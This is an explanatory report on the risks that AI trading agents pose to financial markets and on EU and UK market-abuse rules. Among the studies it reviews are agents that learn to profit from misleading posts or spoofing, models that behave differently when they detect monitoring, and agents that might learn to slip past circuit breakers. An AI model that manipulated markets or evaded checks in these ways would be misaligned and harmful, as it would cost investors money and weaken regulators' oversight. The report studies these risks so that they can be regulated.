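The experiments on false news so far either held prices fixed or simplified how orders move them. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three newer models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) trade and put the results into a market where selling lowers the price. Each model managed 300 shares and saw an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company. Luna sold in 77 per cent of cases and the other two sold in all of them. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

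The researchers also showed the models four hoaxes that had affected real markets. All three models sold after a fake press release from 2000. Luna usually held its shares after a false 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House, often because the report was unconfirmed. Gemini sold in only 28 per cent of decisions when the tweet named President Obama, usually noting that it was a known hoax. When "the President" replaced the name, it sold in 96 per cent. Gemini had apparently memorised the incident without becoming better at judging such claims, and memorising one hoax wouldn't help it with a new one.

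The simulation covers one hour of trading in a single share. The share's underlying value stays at $100, and value traders buy whenever the price is lower. Each agent reconsiders its position every four minutes, with the agents acting at different moments. Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5 per cent as a flash crash. After the false report, 100 DeepSeek agents caused a flash crash in 2 per cent of runs, 150 agents in 30 per cent and 200 agents in 92 per cent. With 300 or more agents, there was a flash crash in every run, whichever of the three models the agents used.

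The speed of selling explains much of this. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Someone who sells 120,000 shares evenly over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so supply and demand balance when the price has fallen by about $2.50. Four hundred agents together own the same number of shares, but most sell within four minutes, at about 470 a second, so the price has to fall by nearly $6. In the simulation it fell by about $9.60, probably because the orders arrived in irregular blocks and liquidity shrank as the price became more volatile.

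Spreading the sales out makes a crash less likely. When agents reconsidered their positions at intervals ranging from one to ten minutes, 400 of them crashed the market in 13 per cent of runs, but 600 still crashed it in 97 per cent. Crashing a more liquid market takes proportionally more agents. In one five times as deep, 1,500 agents always caused a crash. That is about 1 per cent of the agent accounts that Robinhood had reported by September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same share and react to the same report.

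The trading pause that American exchanges apply to large companies' shares did not start in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, because it compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and that average was falling too. A rule that froze the agents' orders after a sudden drop, without consulting the language model, limited the average fall to 1.1 per cent. Requiring a second source for the news prevented the crash unless a second outlet repeated the false report.

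A more familiar safeguard, automatic orders to sell after a 3 per cent loss, made matters far worse. The orders set off a fire sale, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of the test's 450 runs. Agents that stopped trading after such a loss didn't have this effect.

With 400 agents and no safeguards, the false report cost the agents' owners about 5 per cent of their holdings. Someone who had bet against the share before posting the report could have profited. But the price recovered within minutes, partly because the simulated value traders are given the share's true value and unlimited money. The simulated market has no lenders and no other assets, so the experiment can't show whether the disruption would spread to the wider financial system.

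### A simulated society with dishonest agents

In these experiments, the false news came from outside the market. In *WolfSociety*, Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026) placed manipulators inside a market where traders also influence one another, and studied how many it takes to disrupt that market.

The society has between 100 and 2,000 agents, who trade three assets for 30 simulated days. A social network connects each agent to an average of about eight others, though a few have many more connections. Ordinary agents have their own imperfect information and limited attention, and they trust some senders more than others. Some are cautious, some look for undervalued assets, some follow price trends, some follow other agents, and some trade aggressively. Every day they receive information, send messages and trade, and then see how prices and liquidity have changed.

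The researchers gave the harmful agents one of four schemes, based on real cases:

| Scheme | What the harmful agents do | Harmful share at which collapse became likely |
|---|---|---|
| Pump-and-dump | Buy an asset for five days, promote it for ten, then sell | 2.2% to 4.7%, depending on the size of the society |
| Scalping | Promote an asset to a large audience and sell while followers buy | Between 0.3% and 1% |
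| Spoofing | Display orders and quickly cancel them | Between 10% and 15% |
| Wash trading | Trade among themselves to fake activity, then withdraw | None found up to 12% |

Each scheme has its own definition of collapse, apart from small differences between the first two, so the percentages don't show which scheme is the most dangerous. Zhang and colleagues studied the pump-and-dump in most detail. On each day, the simulator calculates

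severity = the smaller of (spread / 0.55) and (market damage)

where market damage is the larger of (price distortion / 0.21) and (liquidity stress / 0.85). The society collapses if severity reaches 1 on any day. Suppose the spread of the harmful messages scores 0.60, price distortion 0.15 and liquidity stress 0.90. The spread is 1.09 times its limit, and liquidity stress is 1.06 times its own, so severity is 1.06 and the society collapses. If the spread had been only 0.40, severity would have been 0.73, however badly the price was distorted.

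### Why the share falls while the number rises

For each size of society, Zhang and colleagues estimated the share of harmful agents at which half of the runs would collapse:

| Agents in the society | Harmful share | Number of harmful agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 5 |
| 200 | 3.6% | 7 |
| 300 | 3.7% | 11 |
| 500 | 3.4% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44 |

They summarize the pattern with a formula in which the share of harmful agents is proportional to N^−0.222, where N is the total number of agents. Under this formula, doubling the size of a society lowers the share of harmful agents by about 14 per cent but raises their number by about 71 per cent.

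Fitting a line to the logarithms of the figures in all six rows of the table gives an exponent of 0.222. The first and last rows alone give 0.25. Starting from 4.7 per cent of 100 agents, the formula predicts 2.4 per cent of 2,000 agents, or 48, compared with the estimate of 44.

The exponent is too uncertain to justify three decimal places. The thresholds for the two largest societies are the highest shares that the researchers tested, which, given how they interpolated, means that exactly half of the 12 runs collapsed at those shares. With one fewer collapse, either society would have had no estimate. Without the largest society the exponent falls to 0.176, and resampling the runs gives a range of 0.15 to 0.28. The evidence that the share falls is therefore fairly strong, but the rate is uncertain.

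A fixed number of harmful agents does less damage in a larger society. Five agents with eight connections each can contact at most 40 others directly, which is 40 per cent of a society of 100 but 2 per cent of a society of 2,000. The effect was almost as strong when Zhang and colleagues kept total liquidity the same, so the greater liquidity of larger markets isn't the main explanation.

Yet harmful agents also strengthen one another. Below the point of collapse, severity was roughly proportional to K^1.68 / N^0.89, where K is the number of harmful agents and N is the total number of agents. Doubling only N cuts severity by nearly half, while doubling only K more than triples it. Doubling both leaves the share of harmful agents unchanged but raises severity by about 70 per cent. A larger society can therefore collapse at a smaller share of harmful agents, although it takes more of them. The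 formula explains the direction of this pattern but overstates its strength, since it implies that the share needed for collapse is proportional to 1 / N^0.47.

### Reach and conformity

Doubling the average number of connections lowered the threshold by 1.7 percentage points, averaged over societies of 300 and 1,000 agents. Making agents more inclined to follow the messages they received raised the threshold by 0.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

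In the experiment, conformity made agents' trades depend more on the messages they received and less on their own information. Extra connections brought the harmful messages to many more agents, but conformity did not. When Zhang and colleagues stopped harmful messages from travelling beyond the first recipients, at every share they tested, fewer than half of the runs collapsed.

The definition of collapse contributes to this result, because it requires harmful messages to have spread widely. Defining collapse by spread alone gave the same thresholds as the full definition. Hiding the manipulated prices from the agents also hardly changed the thresholds, although the experiment was meant to capture how messages and prices reinforce each other. WolfSociety is therefore mainly a model of how a message spreads. Its pattern isn't specific to AI, since a much simpler contagion model, with no market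 or language models, also needed a smaller share but a larger number of harmful participants as the population grew.

Language models play a small part in WolfSociety. At most 10 of the 2,000 agents use one, and the rest follow fixed rules. The models choose settings, such as how strongly to promote an asset and whether to sell, but don't write posts. When the researchers replaced all the language models with rules, the threshold still fell from 4.75 per cent of 100 agents to 3 per cent of 1,000.

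The researchers assigned the harmful agents their role, so WolfSociety can suggest what might happen if someone released many promoters into a market, but not how likely agents are to become promoters by themselves. The limits of 0.55, 0.21 and 0.85 are specific to the simulator, and Zhang and colleagues say that regulators should not use them as thresholds. The results do not imply that a real exchange would collapse if 2.2 per cent of its traders were dishonest.

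### An agent that learned what to post

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, tested whether a program would start posting misleadingly because doing so made money. Like Byrd's earlier agent that learned to spoof, this one used reinforcement learning and was rewarded only for making money. About every 30 seconds, it chose how many shares to buy or sell and a mood score between extremely negative and extremely positive. A small language model, Llama 3.2, then wrote a post about the share in that mood.

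The market replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight shares and one fund. It also contained a trader that read a sample of social media posts about once a minute, judged whether they were mostly positive or negative, and bought or sold accordingly. Nobody told the learning agent that this trader existed or that its second number was related to posts.

The agent made an average of $533 per session when it could not post and $803, about 50 per cent more, when it could. Its average profit was higher with posting for seven of the nine assets. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to influence the other trader for its own benefit. If so, a program can discover misleading promotion as well as spoofing.

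The evidence is weaker than it was for spoofing. The trader that read the posts lost only about $2.50 more per session, while the agent gained $270 more. Nearly all of that money must have come from the replayed orders, which could not react to anything. Perhaps the deceived trader moved the price enough for the agent to profit from the replayed orders, but its trades seem to have been small. Profits also varied so much that, if the 180 trials in each condition were independent, the $270 difference would have a standard error of about $200. Both conditions used the same trading days, however, which may make the comparison more reliable than that.

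Byrd compares profits but doesn't show that the agent praised shares it was about to sell or criticized shares it wanted to buy. Testing a version that posted with random sentiment would have helped separate learned manipulation from the effects of extra posts. The results also come from the same hour of trading on which the agent had practised. Without posts, its average profit fell to about $20 in a later period of the same day. Like the victims in Byrd's spoofing experiment, the trader that read the posts could not adapt.

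Some of the falsehoods were not part of any strategy. One post accused other traders of a pump-and-dump and mentioned a sale of 10,000 shares that had not happened. The learning program had chosen only the post's mood, and Llama made up the rest, so neither part of the system had both an incentive to mislead and control over the post's content. None of these experiments showed a language model deciding by itself to publish something misleading when it had been asked only to make money.

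## The Bank of England's warning that trading models could profit from crises

Most of the simulated markets contained no borrowed money, so they could not show how a fall in prices might reach lenders and the wider economy. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for that kind of spread, warned in 2025 that trading models might learn that they earn more in a crisis and act to cause one.

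### Val and Flo

Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the committee and former trader, had raised the idea a year earlier in a speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). He imagined two neural networks that choose and carry out their own trades. He called this a thought experiment about the future and said he saw nothing like it in the market at the time.

The first network, "Val", estimates what an asset is worth and buys when the price is lower. Programs like Val could make prices more accurate, but Hall expected firms to settle on similar models over time. As more money follows one strategy, each trade earns less, and funds borrow more to keep up their returns. Hall compared this to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose near-collapse in 1998 led the Federal Reserve to coordinate a rescue. Val might also be fragile in the way image-recognition networks are. Researchers have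 made those networks mislabel a panda as a gibbon by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. A tiny change in prices might similarly switch Val from buying to heavy selling, and its supervisors would struggle to tell whether the selling was a mistake or justified.

The second network, "Flo", predicts what other traders will do. If a bond is already cheap but Flo predicts that a large fund will sell more of it, Flo sells too, which pushes the price further from the bond's value. Flo can profit from the sudden imbalances between buyers and sellers that hurt Val. Hall feared that Flo would learn that instability offers the largest profits, and would make any shock worse. Its trading on ordinary days might not reveal this.

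Flo may sell before others have to simply because it has made a good forecast, which is not manipulation in itself. Selling becomes manipulation if Flo does it to push the price down to a level at which others must sell, because the price then gives a false picture of what traders think the bond is worth. Hall pointed out that human traders have the same incentive, and that rules against market abuse already exist to restrain them.

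### From a speech to an official concern

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in a report on AI that trading models might learn that market stress brings profits and take steps "actively to increase the likelihood of such events". It added that models could do this without the people in charge intending it or knowing about it.

The report also explained why this was not yet happening. A program that trades by itself has to decide what to buy, when, how much, and how to respond to other traders. Learning this takes far more good data than learning to forecast a price, and many markets don't produce enough. Neural networks can also behave strangely in conditions unlike their training, which could lose their owners a lot of money. Firms therefore mostly used them inside systems with fixed rules and a person in charge.

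Hall's main experimental evidence was an early version of the study by Dou and colleagues, in which programs learned to collude. Neither the speech nor the report cites an experiment in which a program learned to cause a crisis.

The Bank has stayed fairly calm about the present danger. In October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He named herding and closer links between important markets, such as the British government bond market, as possible future risks. The Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in a letter that described simulations of herding by AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing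 AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In April 2026 the Financial Policy Committee judged that firms had not adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly", as quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *I Built an AI Trading Platform in Six Days. That’s Terrifying* (2026).

In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. She warned that agents responding alike to the same trigger could worsen a crisis, especially if their objectives drift from what their owners or the public want. Regulators therefore need to ask whether the system as a whole can detect and contain what the agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models competently.

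Hall returned to the subject in November 2026, saying that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, singly and in groups. But the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In a survey of financial firms published that October, 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services generally, so they don't show how many firms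 let agents trade.

### Rule books, stress tests and kill switches

Hall's first remedy was to train programs on the rules. In 2022 Anthropic described a way to train a language model to check its answers against a written set of principles, which it called a constitution. Hall suggested that regulators or exchanges could require the constitution of a program like Flo to include their rule books. Firms would have to repeat this training, because neural networks can lose what they learned earlier when they are trained on something new. They would also have to check that the program valued obeying the rules and had not merely learned to avoid detection. Byrd's spoofing agent illustrates how difficult this is, because its victims kept losing heavily after it had learned to satisfy the recogniser.

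Hall also proposed a different kind of stress test. Stress tests usually check whether a firm would survive a given fall in prices. His would search for small market changes that make a trading program react in extreme ways, and for any hidden tendency in the program to make shocks worse. Testing would have to continue after the program started trading, because its behaviour could change as it learned from other programs.

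A language model might behave well only while it is being tested. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) cites experiments in which models changed their conduct when they saw signs of monitoring. The experimenters set out to provoke this, so it may be rare in ordinary use, but it makes a passed test less reassuring. The objection does not apply to a simple Q-learning program, which cannot detect that it is being tested.

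In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, started a simulation project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) puts language-model agents in charge of portfolios in an artificial market. The researchers plan to compare the agents with programs that follow simple rules, look for what makes the agents' trades similar, and test ways to change their behaviour under stress, according to the BIS outline. Breeden said such work could also explore whether to write public goals into the agents' objectives. For example, a program might lose some of its reward for selling heavily in a falling market. A firm that did this alone would probably earn less than its rivals, so regulators might have to require it of every firm.

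The last remedy is to stop the trading. A circuit breaker pauses a market after a large price movement, and a kill switch shuts down a program. Hall argued that every trading program needs limits on its losses and a person who can switch it off, which overlaps with duties that firms already have. Breeden raised the possibility of a switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a collapse. Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, also called for an AI kill switch in September 2026. Many of the programs stopped by a market-wide switch would be market makers, and if the switch removed their offers to buy while people could still sell, prices would fall further.

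### Can a program learn that turmoil pays?

Hall's worry about Flo amounts to a threat to the financial system only if four things are true:

1. Trading agents learn that turmoil pays.
2. They are large enough, alone or together, to cause or deepen it.
3. The fall in prices forces other people to sell.
4. The existing brakes do not stop the fall.

Crises are rare, so a trading program has few chances to learn from them. A program trained on historical prices could learn that betting against banks in September 2008 would have made money. But its trades cannot change those prices, as in Mizuta's backtest, so it could not learn that its own selling might have helped cause the banks to fail.

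But Flo doesn't need to learn about crises to profit from them. On ordinary days, or in a simulator that responds to its trades, it could learn that selling just before an indebted fund has to sell brings a small profit. The same habit would bring a much larger profit during a panic, when many indebted funds have to sell. A language-model agent might not need this practice, since its training data probably includes accounts of traders who made fortunes from crashes. This makes the first step plausible, though no published experiment has demonstrated it in a market with debt.

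Programs can also cause a panic that hurts them. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a study published by the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. The fund failed whatever the investors did if the underlying economy was weak enough, and it could survive even if everyone left when the economy was strong enough. In between, staying made sense only if enough others stayed.

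The Q-learning investors all took their money out, even when the fund was strong enough to survive. Leaving paid a small, certain amount, while staying occasionally paid nothing. Each failure during training lowered a program's estimate of what staying was worth, and after leaving, the program got no new evidence that staying usually paid more. This is close to the over-pruning that made Dou and colleagues' programs trade too cautiously. Shared caution raised those programs' profits, but it left all the investors in the fund worse off.

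Language models never left a strong fund. In the middle range they were unpredictable, and identical models with identical instructions reached different conclusions about what the others would do. Giving each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy brought their decisions closer together but had no effect on the Q-learning programs. Other language-model experiments are less reassuring. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested seven leading models in scenarios including bank runs and lenders deciding whether to renew a loan, and found failures across the models. Preventing a collapse depended on enough agents committing to stay before the panic became self-reinforcing.

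These studies weaken the case for the first step, but there is still reason to worry. The Q-learning investors caused a run even though they had learned to avoid losses, which is nearly the opposite of learning to seek turmoil. A regulator who looked only for programs that profit from crises would miss these investors.

### How large would the agents have to be?

Whatever it has learned, a program can start a crisis in government bonds only if it can move their prices. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that machine-learning programs already account for 60 to 70 per cent of share trading in the United States and other large markets. However, the programs in the Dutch survey forecast prices and followed rules that people had written, so a large share of trading by such programs does not mean that Flo has a large share.

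Many small agents might act like a large one. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that agents built on the same underlying model share a risk that does not shrink as their number grows. This is consistent with Ross and colleagues' finding that capable models make correlated errors. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier’s “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”*, Rajan is less sure that AI systems will act alike. He asked three chatbots to rewrite a verse of "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly and got three different poems. But models that write different poems can still trade in the same way, as Wang and Saxena's three models mostly did after a false report.

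Yet similarity among agents does little to support the second step. A thousand small agents selling on the same news can deepen a fall, but none of them would learn to cause one, because no single agent's order changes the price enough to change its own reward. To learn that, an agent has to be large, or several have to learn to coordinate, as the programs that planned bubbles did. The argument is stronger if the agents only have to worsen a crisis that something else has started, because when buyers have already withdrawn, an order that would normally barely move the price can move it a long way.

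### How a fall in prices forces others to sell

Suppose a group of funds owns £100 billion of bonds, funded by £90 billion of debt and £10 billion of the funds' own money. Their leverage, the ratio of assets to their own money, is ten, the same as that of the single fund in the earlier fire-sale example. If the bonds lose 3 per cent of their value, the funds' own money falls to £7 billion and their leverage rises to almost 14. To return to ten, they must sell £27 billion of bonds, leaving £70 billion.

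In general, funds that want to keep their leverage at L must sell L − 1 times their loss, which here is nine times 3. A loss of £3 billion leads to sales of £27 billion, and those sales lower the price again. How far depends on liquidity. The table follows the same funds through two markets, assuming that each round of sales takes place just before the price falls:

| | Liquid market | Illiquid market |
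|---|---|---|
| Fall in price for each £10 billion sold | 0.5% | 2% |
| First forced sale | £27 billion | £27 billion |
| Second forced sale | £8.5 billion | £34 billion |
| Third forced sale | £2.3 billion | £19.7 billion |
| Total fall in price, including the first 3% | 4.9% | 18.5% |
| Funds' own money left, out of £10 billion | £5.7 billion | £0.6 billion |

Each forced sale in the liquid market is much smaller than the one before, but in the illiquid market the second sale is larger than the first, and the funds lose nearly everything. Flo could profit by betting against the bonds, selling enough to cause the first 3 per cent fall, and buying them back after the forced sales.

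Real funds are less easily forced to sell than this. Many hold spare cash, lenders may give them time, and pension funds or insurers without debts can buy bonds that have become cheap. A fall that lasts ten minutes may force few of them to sell. But this mechanism has operated in important markets without AI. In autumn 2022 the Bank of England had to buy British government bonds after a sharp fall in their price forced pension funds with leveraged investments to sell. The Bank reported in November 2026 that hedge funds cutting their debts had contributed to a fall in the price of French government bonds. The effect on other markets was limited, and the market for British government bonds continued to work well.

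### Would the brakes hold?

Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago, reminded central bankers that they already have defences against traders they don't understand. Lenders demand collateral, regulators limit leverage, and banks must hold capital against losses. None of these requires knowing why a program sold. If the funds in the example had started with £20 billion of their own money instead of £10 billion, their leverage would have been five, and the 3 per cent loss would have forced them to sell £12 billion instead of £27 billion. The limits have to be in place before prices fall, because demands for more collateral afterwards are one reason funds have to sell. The Financial Policy Committee has said that it might adjust its existing work on leverage outside banks if AI made traders behave more alike.

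Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist, has less confidence in circuit breakers and kill switches, which he calls "partly an illusion". He argues that there is an "asymmetric understanding" in which AI agents can learn how people think, while people may be unable to understand or predict the agents. If he is right, a supervisor might not recognize a dangerous strategy in time to stop it. He proposes keeping some markets separate so that people can still trade if the automated ones fail. His slides also list pump-and-dump schemes that AI traders might coordinate in ways nobody could explain.

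His paper deliberately focuses on extreme cases, and he thinks the benefits of AI probably outweigh the risks. Rajan asked whether people are really easier to understand than programs, and whether AI might keep buying while people panic. He thought new policies needed more experience and debate. Saphir reported for Reuters that most central bankers at the conference were more concerned with more immediate problems.

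Simulation provides better evidence on circuit breakers than either economist's argument. In Wang and Saxena's simulated flash crashes, freezing the agents' orders worked where the standard American trading pause failed. So a circuit breaker can work even if nobody understands the agents, as long as it responds to the right signal. But those agents had not learned to avoid the freeze, and an agent like Flo might discover that selling slightly more slowly keeps the market open.

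Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) propose that financial authorities build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of private firms, monitor the use of AI, and set up emergency facilities that operate automatically. In their VoxEU column *AI financial crises*, they argue that AI could calm markets or destabilize them, depending partly on its objectives and on how severe the shock is. But they expect the crises that do occur to be more intense, with stress that once took days or weeks unfolding in minutes or hours. That may be too fast for a central bank whose committee has to meet before it can lend.

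Brunnermeier's work suggests a problem with the automatic facilities. If a central bank always buys bonds after a certain fall, a program can learn to cause the fall, buy at the bottom, and sell to the central bank. He recommends simple, blunt rules, less openness about the central bank's thinking, and real randomness where the bank needs to be unpredictable. An automatic loan at a high interest rate might be harder to exploit than an automatic purchase, since the borrower would have to pay for it. The two proposals still conflict, because a faster and more dependable rescue is easier to plan around.

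### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known real case that combines manipulation with a sudden collapse involved no AI. On 6 May 2010, American shares were already falling because of worries about Greek debt. Shortly after 2:40 p.m. in New York, they plunged. The Dow's loss for the day briefly reached almost 1,000 points, about 9 per cent, and some shares in large companies traded for a cent.

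Five years later, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini futures, which track the S&P 500, from his parents' house in west London. Prosecutors alleged that a program he had commissioned placed large sell orders a few steps above the lowest offer and kept moving them as the market moved, so that they would almost never be filled. On the day of the crash, these orders were worth between $170 million and $200 million and made up at least a fifth of all visible offers to sell. The program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. According to the complaint, Sarao made about $880,000 that day and his orders contributed to the crash. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, but neither charge required prosecutors to prove that he had caused the crash.

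The official report, which the two American market regulators published in September 2010, concentrates on an investment company's sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts and does not mention spoofing. The company began selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Its program aimed to make up 9 per cent of trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The seller's program treated this activity as extra volume and sold faster.

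Later research mostly supports the official account over the prosecutors'. In 2017 Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active high-speed traders had not changed their trading pattern as prices fell. They had never been willing to hold large positions for long, so they could not absorb such a large sale. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, examined the order book and concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. He had also switched his program off by about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, which makes him an unlikely main cause. Earlier in the afternoon, though, his orders may have made other traders less willing to buy.

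The exchange's automatic system ended the fall in the E-mini by pausing trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. Prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. Most shares had regained much of their loss by about 3 p.m., and the Dow closed 3.2 per cent down. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Individual shares had no comparable pause, so regulators introduced one afterwards. This is the pause that failed to start in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

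The crash supports some of the four-step argument. One man working from home could supply a fifth of the visible offers to sell in one of the world's most heavily traded contracts, because orders that never trade cost little to place. A manipulator may therefore need less money than the second step seems to require. A market at the centre of the financial system also collapsed briefly.

But Sarao profited from small distortions that he could repeat, and did not need a crash. The sale that probably did start the crash was a clumsy attempt to reduce risk. The fall also reversed before it could force many indebted funds to sell, and no major bank failed as a result. A crash in the last minutes of trading could have been more dangerous, because funds and their lenders commonly use closing prices to work out how much collateral a borrower owes, and prices would have had no time to recover first.

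## European and British rules on algorithmic market abuse

The American offence of spoofing, to which Sarao pleaded guilty, depends on what the trader intended. The main European rules usually depend on whether an order, trade or post was likely to mislead other people, so they are easier to apply to a program that may not intend anything. The European Union also requires trading firms to control their algorithms, so a regulator can punish poor controls without proving that anyone manipulated a market. Britain kept both sets of rules when it left the EU and also holds senior managers personally responsible for what happens in their part of a firm.

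### What the Market Abuse Regulation forbids

The main prohibition is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation. It covers shares, bonds, derivatives and similar instruments that trade on European venues, wherever the trader happens to be. Article 15 forbids manipulation and attempted manipulation, and Article 12 defines it. These clauses matter most for AI:

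- Article 12(1)(a) covers any trade, order or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or that keeps the price at an artificial level.
- Article 12(2)(c) applies this to orders, including cancelled ones, and names algorithmic strategies. Its examples include orders that make genuine ones harder to identify and orders that start or strengthen a trend.
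- Article 12(1)(c) covers spreading false or misleading information, including rumours on the internet, if the person "knew, or ought to have known" that it was false or misleading.
- Article 12(2)(d) covers people who take a position, voice an opinion about the asset in the media without properly disclosing the position, and then profit from the opinion's effect on the price.

Neither of the clauses on orders mentions intent. If Byrd's Q-learning agent had placed and cancelled its bids on a European exchange, a regulator could have acted against its owner without working out what the agent was trying to do. The owner's only defence under Article 12(1)(a) would be to show that the conduct had a legitimate reason and followed a market practice the regulator had formally accepted, and regulators have accepted very few such practices.

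Intention still matters indirectly. The regulation's annex lists signs of manipulation, such as orders that change how the order book looks and are cancelled before they trade, but honest market makers cancel orders too. The European Commission (2015) described typical abuses in a supplementary regulation and defined spoofing partly by the lack of any intention to let the orders trade. Cartea and colleagues' market maker would be a difficult case because, for Amazon's shares, it placed large bids mainly where it would gain if somebody accepted them, and such bids arguably signal real demand.

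The rules' wording on trends may also cover genuine orders. Dou and colleagues' bubble-planning programs placed only genuine orders, but their trading looks like strengthening a trend. A regulator would still have to show that the price had become misleading and not just wrong.

### Reports, fines and prison

Article 16 requires exchanges to have systems to prevent and detect abuse, and to report suspicious orders and trades to the regulator without delay. Brokers and other firms that arrange or carry out trades professionally must also look for abuse and report any reasonable suspicion. According to guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), this duty also applies to firms that trade with their own money. Such a firm may therefore have to report its own trading program.

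The regulation requires each country to set the maximum fine for manipulation at €5 million or more for a person, and at €15 million or 15 per cent of annual turnover or more for a company. A separate 2014 law, the directive on criminal sanctions for market abuse, covers prison sentences. It requires countries to treat manipulation as a crime at least when it is serious and intentional, and to set the maximum sentence at four years or more.

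The directive also makes companies liable if poor supervision by a senior person allowed "a person under its authority" to commit the crime for the company's benefit. A program is not legally a person. If a program learned to spoof on its own and nobody at the firm knew, there would probably be no intentional crime to hold the company liable for, however bad the supervision was.

### How firms must control their algorithms

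MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, applies before any abuse has happened. Article 17 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have controls that prevent erroneous orders, disorderly markets, and the use of their systems for a purpose contrary to the Market Abuse Regulation. Technical rules known as RTS 6 set out the details.

A firm must test an algorithm before using it and again after any material change. The tests must show, among other things, that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways and still works when markets are under stress. The firm must then introduce it cautiously, with limits on how much and where it trades. The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel some or all of the firm's outstanding orders on every exchange, and it must know which algorithm and which trader are responsible for each order.

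RTS 6 requires algorithmic trading firms to run automated surveillance of all their orders and trades, including cancellations, with alerts ready by the start of the next trading day. High-frequency traders must keep time-stamped records of their orders for five years. Every algorithmic trading firm must check its systems, strategies and governance against the rules once a year and write a report for senior managers to approve.

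Before sending an order, a firm must also check it against limits on price, value, size and the number of messages the firm sends. These checks mainly catch mistakes. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London trying to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader could cancel the rest. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million for its weak controls, although nobody had tried to mislead anyone. A program that spoofs with bids of ordinary size could stay within all these limits.

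In February 2026, ESMA published a non-binding briefing for national regulators that applies these rules to AI (ESMA, 2026). Under the briefing, a firm is engaged in algorithmic trading when software sets the price, size or timing of an order, even if a person has to approve each order. Using a model that only suggests an investment to a trader, who then decides on the order, does not count as algorithmic trading. A firm that buys its algorithm from someone else remains "fully and solely responsible" for following the rules.

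The briefing also says that firms should consider new tests after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change. A Q-learning agent that updates its table after every trade is constantly changing, so a firm following this advice strictly would have to train the agent in a simulator, freeze it, and test the frozen version before letting it trade. Even then, the agent could have learned to manipulate the market while in the simulator, as Byrd's did.

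The test could miss the problem if the firm only replays past prices, as in Mizuta's backtest. ESMA does expect firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and it expects compliance staff to understand in general terms how the algorithms work.

### The British version

The British version of the Market Abuse Regulation still defines manipulation almost as the EU version does, and it covers orders on British, Gibraltar and EU venues. A trader in London who spoofs in Frankfurt could therefore break both British and EU law. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's markets regulator, receives reports of suspected abuse and imposes fines. In November 2026 it raised the minimum penalty for market abuse to £150,000, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA raises minimum market abuse penalty to £150,000* (2026). Britain never took part in the EU's criminal directive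 on market abuse. Its own offences, in the Financial Services Act 2012, carry up to ten years in prison and include knowingly or recklessly making false statements.

Under the senior managers regime, each senior manager of a financial firm is responsible for a defined part of the business. If the firm breaks a rule in that part, the FCA can also penalize the manager, provided it shows that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. It doesn't have to show that the manager knew what the trading algorithm was doing. Firms must also certify every year that the staff who approve trading algorithms are fit for that job.

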